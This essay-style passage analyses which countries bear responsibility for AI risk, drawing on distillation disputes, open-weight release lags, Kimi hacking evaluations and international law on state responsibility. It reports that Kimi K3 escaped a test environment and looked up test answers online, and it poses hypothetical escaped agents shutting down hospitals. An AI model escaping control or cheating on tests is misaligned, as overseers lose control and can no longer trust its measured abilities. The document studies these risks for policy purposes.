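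Some people still have a good excuse. Caney (2020), in *Notes to Climate Justice*, describes drivers who buy a car because it passed its emissions tests, unaware that the manufacturer cheated. A health ministry that bought an AI system relying on falsified safety tests would be in the same position.

### Earlier AI researchers

People imagined dangerous machines long before anyone could build them. Samuel Butler described them in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that the computing pioneer Alan Turing cited the book when he raised the possibility of machines taking control. If Arrhenius's paper did not rule out ignorance as an excuse for burning coal, Butler's novel and Turing's remark, which was published only after his death, can hardly rule it out for developing AI. A researcher who trained a small neural network to read postcodes in the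 1990s had no more reason to expect a catastrophe than most mill owners did.

The excuse weakened gradually during the 2010s. Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. Their paper, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), described a field in which some people were concerned about superintelligent AI and others ignored it or considered it science fiction. By 2016 the worry had reached ordinary researchers. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) cites a survey from that year of people who had published at a leading machine-learning conference. The median respondent gave a 5% chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction.

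Google's researchers published the transformer a year later. They could have known about the general concern, but they were trying to improve machine translation and had little reason to connect their design with extinction. They have a better excuse than a company that trained a much larger transformer in 2024, after its chief executive had signed a warning.

Butt's test would divide the earlier researchers by what they did once they knew of the danger. Hinton, whose work in the 1980s helped make today's systems possible, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about it. His departure is some evidence that he would have acted differently had he known earlier, although leaving at the end of a career is easier than giving one up at the start. Researchers who came to accept the danger and carried on as before are more like the pesticide company. On Butt's view, they could owe something even for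 their early work, without being to blame for it.

The question of ignorance matters less for countries' contributions to AI risk than for their carbon emissions. The world's AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of what existed at the end of that year was less than a year old, and its buyers could all have read the Bletchley Declaration. Excusing contributions made before 2016 would exclude some important published methods but hardly any of the chips.

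## Copying, open release and theft of AI models

AI chips stay in the data centre where their owner installs them, but the abilities of a model trained on them can reach other countries within months. If a Chinese company copies a dangerous ability from an American one, the share of the resulting risk assigned to each country depends on how the Chinese company got the ability, and on whether the American company agreed to share it or could have prevented the copying.

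### Routes across borders

| Route | What moves | Does the original developer agree? | Can the developer recall it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published research | Methods and results | Yes | No |
| Staff changing jobs | Skills and know-how | Often has no say | No, though contracts may protect trade secrets |
| Open-weight release | The whole trained model | Yes | No |
| Licensed access | Use of a model on the developer's servers | Yes | Yes, by closing the account, but customers keep the outputs |
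| Distillation (training one model on another's outputs) | Some of the model's abilities | Sometimes | No, but the developer can block further access |
| Theft of weights | The whole trained model | No | No |

A company that has a model's weights (its trained parameters) needs only the hardware to run it, while a company that has read a research paper still needs chips, data and engineers to build a model. The best-known loss of weights was the leak of Meta's LLaMA model, which someone posted online within about a week of Meta giving it to approved researchers in February 2023.

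Moonshot, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, illustrates several of these routes. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and its models build on Google's transformer design. American officials accuse it of distilling American models. Moonshot also publishes its models' weights, and American companies use them. The coding company Cursor used Kimi to help build its agent Composer 2, and Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model, according to Fortune (2026). If K2.5 was trained on outputs from Anthropic's Claude, some of Claude's abilities could have passed through a Chinese model into another American one.

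### Accusations of distillation

Developers routinely distil their own models, for example to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic argued that models copied this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. According to the trade publication TechInformed, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives the same month that DeepSeek was trying to free-ride on American developers' work.

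The US government then made similar accusations. In July the White House adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model (Chow 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA described distillation as the core of six companies' development strategy: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (CyberScoop). The agencies also thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

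EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) summarises new counts that Anthropic published that month. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and 23 million to Moonshot from May through July, and more than 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July. These averaged about 1.6 million a day for Alibaba, 0.9 million for DeepSeek and 0.25 million for Moonshot.

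China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound". Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, had said earlier in the year that a shortage of compute forced the company to concentrate on fundamental research and efficiency. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, mocked the July accusation. Xian wrote that Fable 5 was released on 1 July and Kimi K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot would have had to train a frontier model in 15 days. Other AI experts complained that officials had given no evidence, and argued that distillation is not theft of intellectual property because nobody holds copyright in a model's outputs.

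Xian's dates make it very unlikely that Moonshot built all of K3 from Fable 5's outputs, but Moonshot could still have used those outputs late in training, or used earlier Claude models. The dates are also open to question, because *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts Fable 5 as publicly available from about 9 June, which would have given Moonshot five weeks.

The American evidence is also incomplete, because a count of exchanges does not show how much the other company's model learned from them. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse. China also has many AI researchers. In a Carnegie Endowment sample of authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States, according to EconoTimes. Distillation probably helped some Chinese developers, but nobody outside the companies can say how much of a model's abilities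 came from it.

### How far open-weight models trail

Raschka measures the delay before an ability becomes available for anyone to download. He counts the time from the first day a public closed model scored at least as well as the downloadable model on an index of AI capability to the day the developer published the downloadable model's weights.

| Open-weight model | Country of developer | Lag on release |
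|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | China | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | 175 days |

On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model, 93 days behind the leading closed models. Amazon Ergo was the best American open-weight model, 177 days behind. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so open-weight models are probably further behind the most advanced work.

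Other measures give somewhat different lags. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its index of general capability. Barry finds a lag of six to seven months on cyber skills in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Open-weight models may therefore look closer to the leaders than they are, perhaps because some developers train for well-known tests.

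The countries that publish the leading open-weight models have also changed. In a timeline of key releases in Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026), the 2023 entries come from Meta and the French company Mistral, and all four entries from the first ten months of 2026 come from China. Governments could restrict such releases. The United States debated a ban in 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

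### Hacking skills in Kimi K3.1 Pro

British and American government testers examined Kimi K3 before Moonshot released its successor. K3's safeguards did not block work on cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 completed an average of 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. TechInformed reports that the testers concluded K3 could autonomously attack small, weakly defended business systems if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

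Moonshot's next model, K3.1 Pro, became much better at hacking during training. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that before publishing the weights, Moonshot removed security-related material from two stages of training but kept the general coding tasks. Moonshot then tested whether the model could exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux operating system. The test scores come from Maier and from Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

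| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro trained with the security material | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The removal lowered the model's score by 9.5 percentage points, only about a sixth of its gain over K3. Anyone who downloads the weights can also modify the model, so the reduction may not last.

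Moonshot says its policy is not to publish weights that would extend hacking ability beyond that of the best existing models, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company says K3.1 Pro still trails closed models that have been public for at least three months, and that open-weight models help defenders find flaws in old software that rarely gets a security review. But the same hacking ability is more dangerous in a model that anyone can run privately, because the developer of a closed model can watch for attacks and cut off the attacker.

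### When a later choice breaks the chain

Lawyers and philosophers have long held that a later choice can break a chain of causation. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré defended this idea in *Causation in the Law* (1959), arguing that people normally trace harm back to a free, deliberate and informed act intended to cause it, and no further. If a shop sells a kitchen knife and the buyer fatally stabs someone with it, the buyer, not the shop, caused the death.

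Applied to countries, this idea would assign the risk from misuse of a model to the country where the misuser lives. It would be much less useful for assigning the risk from accidents and loss of control. Constantin reports that K3 escaped from a test environment in August and looked up the answers to a test online. If a published model escaped from a careful user in Brazil and did serious damage, nobody would have chosen the harm, so there would be no deliberate act between the developer and the damage.

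### Misuse of a published model

Suppose a developer publishes a model and a stranger uses it to shut down a hospital. The stranger is plainly culpable, but the developer is arguably to blame too, because it could foresee such an attack. In 1975 the Supreme Court of California upheld a verdict against a radio station that had offered a prize to the first listener to find a travelling disc jockey. The contest had encouraged listeners to speed, and two teenagers who chose to race each other to the disc jockey killed another driver by forcing him off the road.

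A developer that has tested its model's hacking skills can hardly claim that a later attack was unforeseeable. But foreseeability alone is too broad a test, because every carmaker can foresee that some people will drive drunk. Negligence also depends on whether the benefits of release justified the risk and whether a reasonable precaution would have reduced it. Moonshot's removal of training data helps its case on this test, though the 81% score weakens it.

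Complicity is harder to show because an accomplice normally has to know about a wrong and mean to help with it. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided a terrorist attack, largely because they had offered the same service to everyone and had not knowingly helped with that attack. A developer that publishes a model for general use is in a similar position. A developer that keeps serving a customer after learning that the customer attacks hospitals is much closer to being an accomplice.

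But a developer can learn that about a customer only if it runs the model itself. A developer that publishes the weights gives up the ability to find out, and it would be strange if that made it less responsible. A negligence standard avoids this problem, because a court can judge the decision to publish by what the developer knew at the time.

### Stolen models

A developer that guards its model poorly makes theft easier, even though it has not agreed to share the model. English courts have decided similar cases in different ways. In 1970 the House of Lords held that the government could be liable after young offenders escaped from officers who were supposed to be watching them and damaged a yacht. In 1993 the Court of Appeal held that a bus company was not liable after it left a minibus unattended with the key in the ignition and a thief took it and killed a cyclist.

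The case for liability is stronger when a frontier model is stolen than it was for the minibus. The minibus thief gained no unusual power to do harm, because the roads are full of similar vehicles, whereas someone who steals a frontier model's weights may gain abilities that only a few companies have. Preventing that is the main reason for guarding the weights, so poor security is careless because it risks such a theft.

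If the developer took every reasonable precaution and a thief succeeded anyway, the developer is not culpable for the theft. It still made a causal contribution, because there would have been nothing to steal without its work. It may also have remedial duties, such as warning other governments about what the stolen model can do. Which precautions are reasonable also depends on the likely thief. A developer whose security would stop criminals but not a foreign intelligence service can't treat theft by that service as a surprise, and has to ask whether to wait until it can protect the model before building it.

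Distillation raises a similar question of security. Anthropic had detected three distillation campaigns by February 2026, before the much larger number of exchanges it attributes to Alibaba. In October it reported that new safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%. If those early results hold, Anthropic is less responsible for copying after the safeguards than for copying before them. A company that copies a model without permission is still responsible for doing so, and for any failure to add safeguards to the copy.

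### Independent discovery

When a rival in another country reaches the same result independently, each country is the source of its own developer's model. The first developer is not responsible for the rival's model as a copy, although it may have shown that the result was possible or pressured the rival to hurry.

Most real cases combine copying with independent work, so the risk added by copying depends on how much sooner it made the second model available. Suppose a rival's model adds a 1% risk of catastrophe for each year it is in use, and copying lets the rival finish it three months early. The copying then adds about 0.25 percentage points of risk, because the rival would have created the rest anyway. If the rival could never have built the model alone, copying accounts for all of the risk.

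The figure missing from the calculation is how long open-weight developers would have taken without copying. Raschka's lags can't supply it because they measure how long those developers took with whatever copying occurred.

### Full and divided responsibility

Blaming a thief more need not mean blaming a careless developer less. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued in *Sharing Responsibility* (1985) that several people can each be fully responsible for the same outcome. If two people plan a murder together, for example, each is fully responsible for it. Similarly, a thief can be fully culpable for an attack while the developer is fully culpable for leaving the model unprotected, though what the thief did is worse.

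Shares of the cost have to add up to 100%. Suppose an attack with a stolen model causes $100 million of damage, and a court assigns 70% of the fault to the thief and 30% to the developer. Under joint and several liability, the victims can collect the whole $100 million from the developer, which may then try to recover $70 million from the thief. If each party owes only its own share, the victims get $30 million from the developer and have to pursue the thief for the rest. A thief who is bankrupt or beyond the reach of the courts will pay nothing, so the rule determines whether the developer or the victims lose the $70 million.

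Countries would face the same choice if a thief operated from a state that refused to cooperate. Causal shares are a separate matter. If both the model and the misuser were necessary for the harm, the Shapley method assigns half to each, regardless of fault.

### Copied models and exported fuel

Fossil-fuel technology also spread between countries. Britain restricted the emigration of skilled workers until 1824 and the export of many kinds of machinery until 1843, but other countries industrialised anyway. Climate accountants don't assign Britain the emissions of foreign factories that copied its steam engines. They can leave out the inventor because they can count each tonne of carbon dioxide at the factory that emits it.

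Fuel exporters are a closer comparison for developers that publish models, because both supply something that other people use to create danger. Courts have begun to consider an oil producer's part in the emissions from burning its oil. In *Finch v Surrey County Council* (2024), the UK Supreme Court ruled that a council should have assessed those emissions before approving new oil wells, because somebody would inevitably burn the oil. The ruling concerned planning, not liability. Its reasoning also fits AI less well, because nearly all extracted oil ends up as fuel, while most people who download a model will do nothing dangerous with it.

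Burning fuel uses it up, so a coal exporter has to dig up and ship more for each new tonne of emissions, and can stop at any time. A developer needs to publish a model only once, and thousands of people can then use copies of it at the same time without needing anything more from the developer.

Misusing a model requires chips in a particular place, so in principle an accountant could count the risk there, as with carbon. But it may take very few chips. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page. At one byte per parameter, the weights would fit in the memory of about 35 H100s. That is less than a twentieth of the threshold for the American rule on remote access, and about two-millionths of the AI compute that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025.

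The cost of doing harm can be small too. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cost at roughly $1,000. A serious attack could therefore come from a country with almost none of the world's compute, whereas no country could cause a measurable part of global warming for $1,000.

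If a large coal exporter stopped selling, the price would usually rise and people would burn less coal, so exporters are only partly right when they argue, as they often do, that a competitor would sell instead. But restraint by one AI developer may achieve nothing if another publishes an equally capable model, because a single release can supply everyone who has the hardware. On Moonshot's own test, for instance, DeepSeek's open-weight model was already better at hacking than K3.1 Pro.

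If developers in two countries publish equally dangerous models, each country's last-in share is zero, as in the earlier example of two developers that would build the same model. If only one developer publishes such a model, it accounts for all the added risk.

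## When a company's conduct becomes a state's responsibility

Private companies build most frontier models, so tracing a model's risk to a country assumes that the country answers for what its companies do. There are three possible grounds for that assumption:

- The state directed the company's conduct or adopted it as its own.
- The state failed to take reasonable measures to regulate the company.
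- The country's citizens belong to a collective that permits the company's work and profits from it.

International law recognises state direction, adoption and failure to regulate. The argument about citizens is a moral one.

### Direction and adoption

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. According to its commentary, a state could in theory be held responsible for the conduct of every person and company linked to it by nationality or incorporation. International law avoids this, both to limit a state's responsibility to what it does as an organisation and to respect the autonomy of people acting on their own account. OpenAI's conduct is therefore not an act of the United States merely because OpenAI is an American company.

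A company's conduct does count as the state's in certain cases:

- The company is using governmental powers that the law has given it (Article 5). If a railway company has police powers, its arrests are acts of the state but its ticket sales are not.
- The company is acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control (Article 8).
- The state adopts the conduct as its own (Article 11).

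Article 8 requires the state to have control over the particular conduct. In the 1980s the United States financed and supplied the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. When Nicaragua sued, the judges held the United States responsible for its own support, but not for the contras' abuses in general. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place.

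A government would be responsible for an attack on a foreign power grid if it ordered a company to build a model and carry out the attack with it, but probably not if it only gave the company subsidies and cheap electricity. State ownership isn't enough either. After Iran's national oil company seized an American firm's property, a tribunal declined to treat this as Iran's act because there was no proof that Iran had used its ownership to direct the seizure. Close ties between Chinese AI companies and their government would therefore not settle whether China is responsible for a particular model. American agencies have said that the Chinese government was probably aware of its companies' distillation, but that would not show that the government directed it.

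A state can become responsible for private conduct by adopting it, as Iran did after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979. The militants were not acting for Iran at first, although Iran was responsible for failing to protect the embassy. The occupation became Iran's own act when Iran's leaders endorsed it and kept it going. Similarly, a government that discovered an escaped AI agent attacking a rival country and chose to keep the attack going would probably have adopted it. A president does not adopt a company's conduct by congratulating the company on its new model.

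### The duty to regulate

In 1862 a private shipyard near Liverpool built the *Alabama*, a warship that the Confederacy used against American merchant ships. The United States claimed compensation from Britain, which was neutral in the American Civil War. Britain argued that it owed only the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The arbitrators rejected this argument because they thought it overlooked a neutral state's obligation to amend its laws when they were insufficient, as the International Law Commission (2001) recounts in its articles on preventing transboundary harm. By the same reasoning, a government could not excuse an AI disaster by saying that no law let it stop a training run.

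The International Court of Justice applied a similar duty to greenhouse gases in a unanimous advisory opinion in July 2025. It said that when a state fails to regulate private companies, the wrongful act is that failure rather than the emissions themselves. The state can therefore be responsible without the companies' conduct being attributed to it. The court was responding to governments that had argued they could not answer for private companies' emissions.

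The standard is due diligence, which requires a state to take reasonable measures against harm but not to guarantee that none occurs. The court did not discuss AI, so the right-hand column below is an inference from what it required for climate change.

| Climate change | Possible equivalent for frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Rules for public and private operators, with monitoring and enforcement | Mandatory safety tests, with inspectors who can enter a laboratory |
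| Actively seeking scientific information about the risk | Government testing of models and compulsory incident reports |
| Using readily available technology to reduce the risk | Isolating models during dangerous tests and protecting their weights from theft |
| Assessing the risk of a harmful activity beforehand | A risk assessment before a large training run or release |
| Notifying and consulting other states | Warning them about a stolen model or an escaped agent |

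Due diligence requires more of a state when the harm is more probable and serious. It also requires more of wealthier and more capable states, so the United States and China would have to do more than a country with one small developer. The precautionary principle applies too, and the court held that a state fails in its duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks".

The opinion is hard to apply to AI mainly because the court was describing a duty to protect the environment. An AI system that shut down another country's hospitals might kill thousands of people without harming the environment. The court had set out a broader rule in the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), about mines in Albanian waters that damaged British warships. It held that no state may knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. But "knowingly" makes that rule harder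 to apply to a government that never checked what its developers were doing.

International law also treats a country's local governments as part of the state. California's reporting law would therefore count as American regulation, and its suit against OpenAI as American enforcement. If Congress cancelled state AI laws without replacing them, that would count against the United States.

### Several contributing states

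Governments also told the court that climate change has too many causes to hold any one state responsible. The court held that the duty to prevent harm applies even when many states and companies together cause the harm and any one state's share is difficult to identify. States have to consider how their activities interact with others'. An injured state can bring a claim against one contributor without suing the rest.

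This reasoning applies well to an AI race, in which two developers create more risk together than they would separately. A government could not defend lax regulation by arguing that its own developer would be fairly safe without rivals. It might still argue that strict regulation would only let a less careful country take the lead. That argument would affect which measures are reasonable, but the government would still have to consider what measures it could take.

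The court relied partly on scientists' ability to measure each state's emissions, and nobody can measure AI risk in that way. But a claimant does not need to know a state's share of the risk to show that its government failed to regulate. A state that required no safety tests could be in breach whether its share was 20% or 80%.

### Why breach and compensation have different tests

Suppose the law requires landlords to install smoke alarms. An inspector can order a landlord to install one even if there has never been a fire. But a tenant can claim compensation only for a loss that the missing alarm contributed to.

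Similarly, the court held that under international law a state can be responsible for a wrongful act "whether the act causes harm or not", because the duty is about how the state behaves. The state must end any continuing breach and may have to offer assurances that it won't happen again. Reparation is meant to undo the consequences of the wrongful act, so a claimant seeking it has to show damage and "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the act and the damage.

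For climate change, the claimant has to establish two links:

1. Human-caused climate change was responsible for the event or trend that did the damage.
2. A particular state or group of states was responsible for some part of that damage.

The court considered that science can often establish the first link. The second link depends on the facts of each claim, and research such as Callahan and Mankin's on oil companies' share of losses from extreme heat could help to establish it.

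Suppose that an AI agent escapes from a developer during testing and shuts down hospitals in Kenya. The first link may be easier to prove than for a heatwave, because computer logs can identify the agent. To prove the second, Kenya would have to show that the failure of the developer's government to regulate contributed to the escape. If the developer had taken every precaution that a competent regulator would have required, and the agent escaped anyway, the government's breach did not cause the damage. Kenya would find it even harder to win compensation from a second country whose developer had pressured the first developer to hurry.

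When the amount of damage is uncertain, the International Court of Justice may, in exceptional cases, award a lump sum based on the evidence and on fairness. Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, cites the Democratic Republic of the Congo's claim against Uganda over armed conflict. Congo sought about $13 billion and received $325 million, or 2.5% of that.

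A state could not win compensation for an AI catastrophe that has not happened, but it could ask another state to stop neglecting its duty to regulate. The court held that any state can make such a demand over climate change, because every state has an interest in protecting the atmosphere. Whether states owe each other protection from AI catastrophe in the same way is an open question.

### Limits of the opinion

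This advisory opinion is not binding, but it interprets customary international law, which binds every state, including those that leave the Paris Agreement. Foster expects governments and courts to take the opinion seriously, and describes the duty to regulate private companies as the opinion's "golden thread".

It would be hard to turn the court's reasoning into a judgment about AI. The court can decide a dispute between states only if they consent, and neither the United States nor China accepts its jurisdiction in general. Foster points to another obstacle, the *Monetary Gold* principle, which bars the court from deciding a case if it would have to rule on the legal interests of a state outside the case. Kenya might be unable to sue one country over an AI race if the judges would also have to decide whether an absent rival broke the law.

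The opinion also gives little support to the idea that states should pay simply because they contributed. The court did not include the polluter pays principle in the law it applied. According to Foster, the court saw the principle as mainly about private actors and strict liability, and left open whether international law might develop such liability for lawful acts.

### A duty to regulate extinction risk

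Few legal scholars have asked whether states must regulate the risk of human extinction from AI. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that they must.

1. AI might cause human extinction, and experts do not agree on the probability.
2. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, and applies to any threat to humanity's existence, not only to environmental ones.
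3. Under human rights law, the right to life requires states to take positive steps to protect people.
4. States must therefore regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction, even without scientific certainty.

Druzin and colleagues find that existing rules don't meet this obligation. In their view, the EU's AI Act does not directly address extinction risk, although it requires that people be able to shut down certain systems.

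The second step is the most contestable. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the exact legal scope of the precautionary principle. The International Court of Justice gave the principle real weight in 2025, but as a guide to due diligence in preventing environmental harm. Applying it to every existential threat requires a further argument. Even if the duty exists, it may demand little. Governments could disagree about whether it requires inspections, licences or a halt to frontier training, and each could claim its own measures were enough.

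The right to life also supports a more specific argument about the United States, which ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, interprets it as requiring states to protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including those from private companies. In the committee's view, the duty covers people abroad if the effect on them is direct and reasonably foreseeable, and a state can breach it before anyone dies.

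In 2023 a White House research plan listed "existential risk" from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, as a long-term risk, so the American government can hardly claim that it never foresaw the danger. The European Court of Human Rights has held that states must regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities. If the same standard applies under the covenant, and the United States has no such rules for the most advanced AI, it is violating the right to life.

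There are several objections to this argument:

- The United States rejects the committee's view of how far the duty extends, both to people abroad and to the conduct of private companies.
- One mention in a research plan does not show that the threat is foreseeable enough, especially as experts disagree about it.
- A duty to prevent every foreseeable death in the world would be impossible to fulfil. The argument needs some limit, such as a focus on dangers that come from companies a state can regulate.

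The committee can make recommendations but can't impose penalties. Individuals can't complain to it about the United States, but other states can if they, like the United States, have accepted its procedure for complaints between states. China has signed the covenant but never ratified it, so of the two leading countries, the argument applies fully only to the United States.

Climate law offers some support for using human rights in this way. According to ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*, a short guide to the 2025 opinion, the court found that climate change can impair human rights, including the right to life, and held that states must take the measures needed to protect those rights.

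### Low-probability disasters

The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm fit AI more closely in one respect, because they cover harm to people and property as well as the environment, and expressly include activities with a "low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". A state has to prevent such harm or at least minimise the risk. The test is whether a properly informed observer would recognise the danger, regardless of what the developer believes. Countries likely to be affected have a right to be consulted but no veto.

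However, the articles apply only to harm that results from an activity's "physical consequences". The commission added this limit to exclude harm from economic and social policies. In its example, the articles cover the risk that a weapons stockpile explodes by accident, but not the use of those weapons in a war, because that would result from a later decision.

By analogy, they probably exclude a catastrophe in which a terrorist uses a published model to design a weapon, because the terrorist's decision comes between the model and the harm. Loss of control is more like the exploding stockpile, since nobody decides to cause the disaster. Unlike explosives, though, a model is dangerous because of the instructions it can send to other machines rather than its physical properties. A lawyer could argue that a model had physical consequences if it opened a dam's floodgates, but would find this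 much harder to argue if it destroyed bank records.

The articles also have limited legal force. *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Pemmaraju, 2023) reports that the UN General Assembly took note of them but did not make them a treaty, though parts of them reflect duties that courts already recognise. The commission cites a 1986 fire at the Swiss chemical company Sandoz that polluted the Rhine. Switzerland acknowledged that it had failed to regulate the industry with due diligence.

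### Citizens who permit and profit

Suppose the employees of a factory own it together, and a majority votes to keep a polluting process because it is cheaper. The philosopher David Miller uses a case like this in *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007) to argue that the outvoted employees should share the cost of the damage, because they had a fair chance to influence the decision and they share the profits. He thinks nations can be responsible in a similar way.

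Holly Lawford-Smith argues in *Not in Their Name* (2019) that ordinary citizens are not culpable for what their states do, because they have too little control over it. Her disagreement with Miller is limited, since he is mainly concerned with who should bear the costs, not who deserves blame. Taxpayers would bear much of the cost of any compensation a state paid, so even holding a state responsible on legal grounds requires some justification for charging them.

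The argument applies unevenly to AI. American voters can replace a government that fails to regulate developers, but Chinese citizens can't, so it is harder to say they permit what Chinese companies do. Profits also cross borders, so nationality is a poor guide to who is responsible if profit is what matters. Norway's government pension fund, for example, owns shares in Nvidia, which gives Norwegians a stake in American AI that many Americans don't have.

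### Liability for private launches

Under space law, a state can have to pay for damage by a private company even if it neither directed the company nor failed to regulate it. The 1972 Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects puts liability on the launching state, which is any state that launches an object, arranges its launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. If a private company's rocket takes off from Florida and crashes on a house in Portugal, the United States is liable. Portugal has to show that the rocket caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. If two states launch an object jointly, Portugal can claim the full amount from either.

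Liability for damage from private space launches gives governments a strong reason to supervise them. The United States licenses these launches and requires companies to have insurance or enough money to cover claims. A similar treaty for AI could make a state liable for damage caused by any frontier model trained on its territory, so its taxpayers would lose money if its inspectors were lax.

But a launch takes place at a known site on a known day, and debris often shows whose rocket it was, whereas AI developers can spread training across several countries, and other people can copy and alter the finished model. Developers might also move to countries outside the treaty, as shipowners register vessels in countries with lenient rules. Governments carried out nearly all launches in 1972, so they were mostly agreeing to pay for their own accidents. The United States and China would now have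 to accept liability for large private AI industries. The treaty also would not solve the problem of how to pay for a catastrophe that exceeded a state's resources.

### Victims in other countries

Victims could also sue the company itself. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that national liability rules leave gaps when AI systems cross borders. In one example, a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American open-weight model, and the chatbot gives patients false information. The patients may have a fairly clear claim against the local company, but it is unsettled whether the American developer owes them anything. They would also have to establish which country's courts can hear the case and which country's law applies. Countries differ in how much compensation they allow and how well their courts work.

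Oweke, in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, describes a similar problem with cancer detection systems. Developers trained some systems on data from rich countries, and those systems misdiagnose patients elsewhere. Oweke attributes such failures to a lack of shared standards, not bad faith, and sees the United Nations as a possible place to agree on standards.

Tran looks to nuclear power, vaccines and other fields for ideas that might fill the gaps, including strict liability and shared compensation funds. One objection is that courts already handle cross-border claims over air crashes and faulty products, so AI may need clearer rules more than new institutions. Tran raises another objection, that governments may struggle to justify using public money to insure private AI companies.

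### A company in three countries

Suppose an American company trains a model in a Norwegian data centre. During training, the model escapes and shuts down hospitals in Kenya. The company repairs the fault and then sells access to the model in Brazil, where a Brazilian customer uses it to attack a Kenyan bank.

| Rule | United States (headquarters) | Norway (training) | Brazil (users) |
|---|---|---|---|
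| Attribution | Only if it directed or adopted the conduct | Same | Same |
| Due diligence | Regulate the company's decisions | Regulate the data centre | Police misuse by customers |
| 2001 prevention articles, if they apply | Possibly a shared duty | Main duty for the training | No duty for the training |
| AI treaty modelled on the space convention | Perhaps liable, if it counts as arranging the training | Liable | Not liable |

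None of the three governments directed the company or the attacker, so neither incident is a state's own act. For the escape, Kenya could ask whether the United States required the company to contain dangerous models and whether Norway checked what was running in its data centre. Brazil had no part in the escape. For the attack on the bank, Kenya could ask whether Brazil tried to catch the attacker and whether the United States required the company to watch for misuse. Norway would probably have no further duty if the released model ran on servers elsewhere.

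The prevention articles give priority to territory when countries have competing claims to jurisdiction, which would make Norway chiefly responsible for the training. Where more than one state has jurisdiction, each must comply. American export controls instead depend on where a company is headquartered. Norwegian officials can inspect the building and cut off its electricity, but they may know little about the model. American officials can demand the company's test results and question its executives. Due diligence can account for this difference because it depends on what each government was able to do.

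Kenya might find that all three governments, or none of them, had broken their duties. Unlike shares of emissions, these findings do not add up to 100%. Norway and Kenya both accept the International Court of Justice's general jurisdiction, subject to conditions, but the United States does not, so the easiest state to sue could be the one that knew least about the model.

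## The claim of leading states to be the safest developers

A government that regulates its AI developers lightly can argue that stricter rules would let a less careful country take the lead. If that is true, its developers lower the world's risk by building frontier models, and the government may deserve credit for them rather than blame. The United States, China and Anthropic have each published reasons to trust them with advanced AI. Neither government says outright that its own developers are the safest, so the full argument has to be inferred from what they have written.

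### The American plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) describes a race for global dominance that the United States and its allies must win. It argues that whoever has the largest AI industry will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. The plan recommends cutting regulation, building data centres faster, exporting American technology to allies and denying advanced chips to adversaries.

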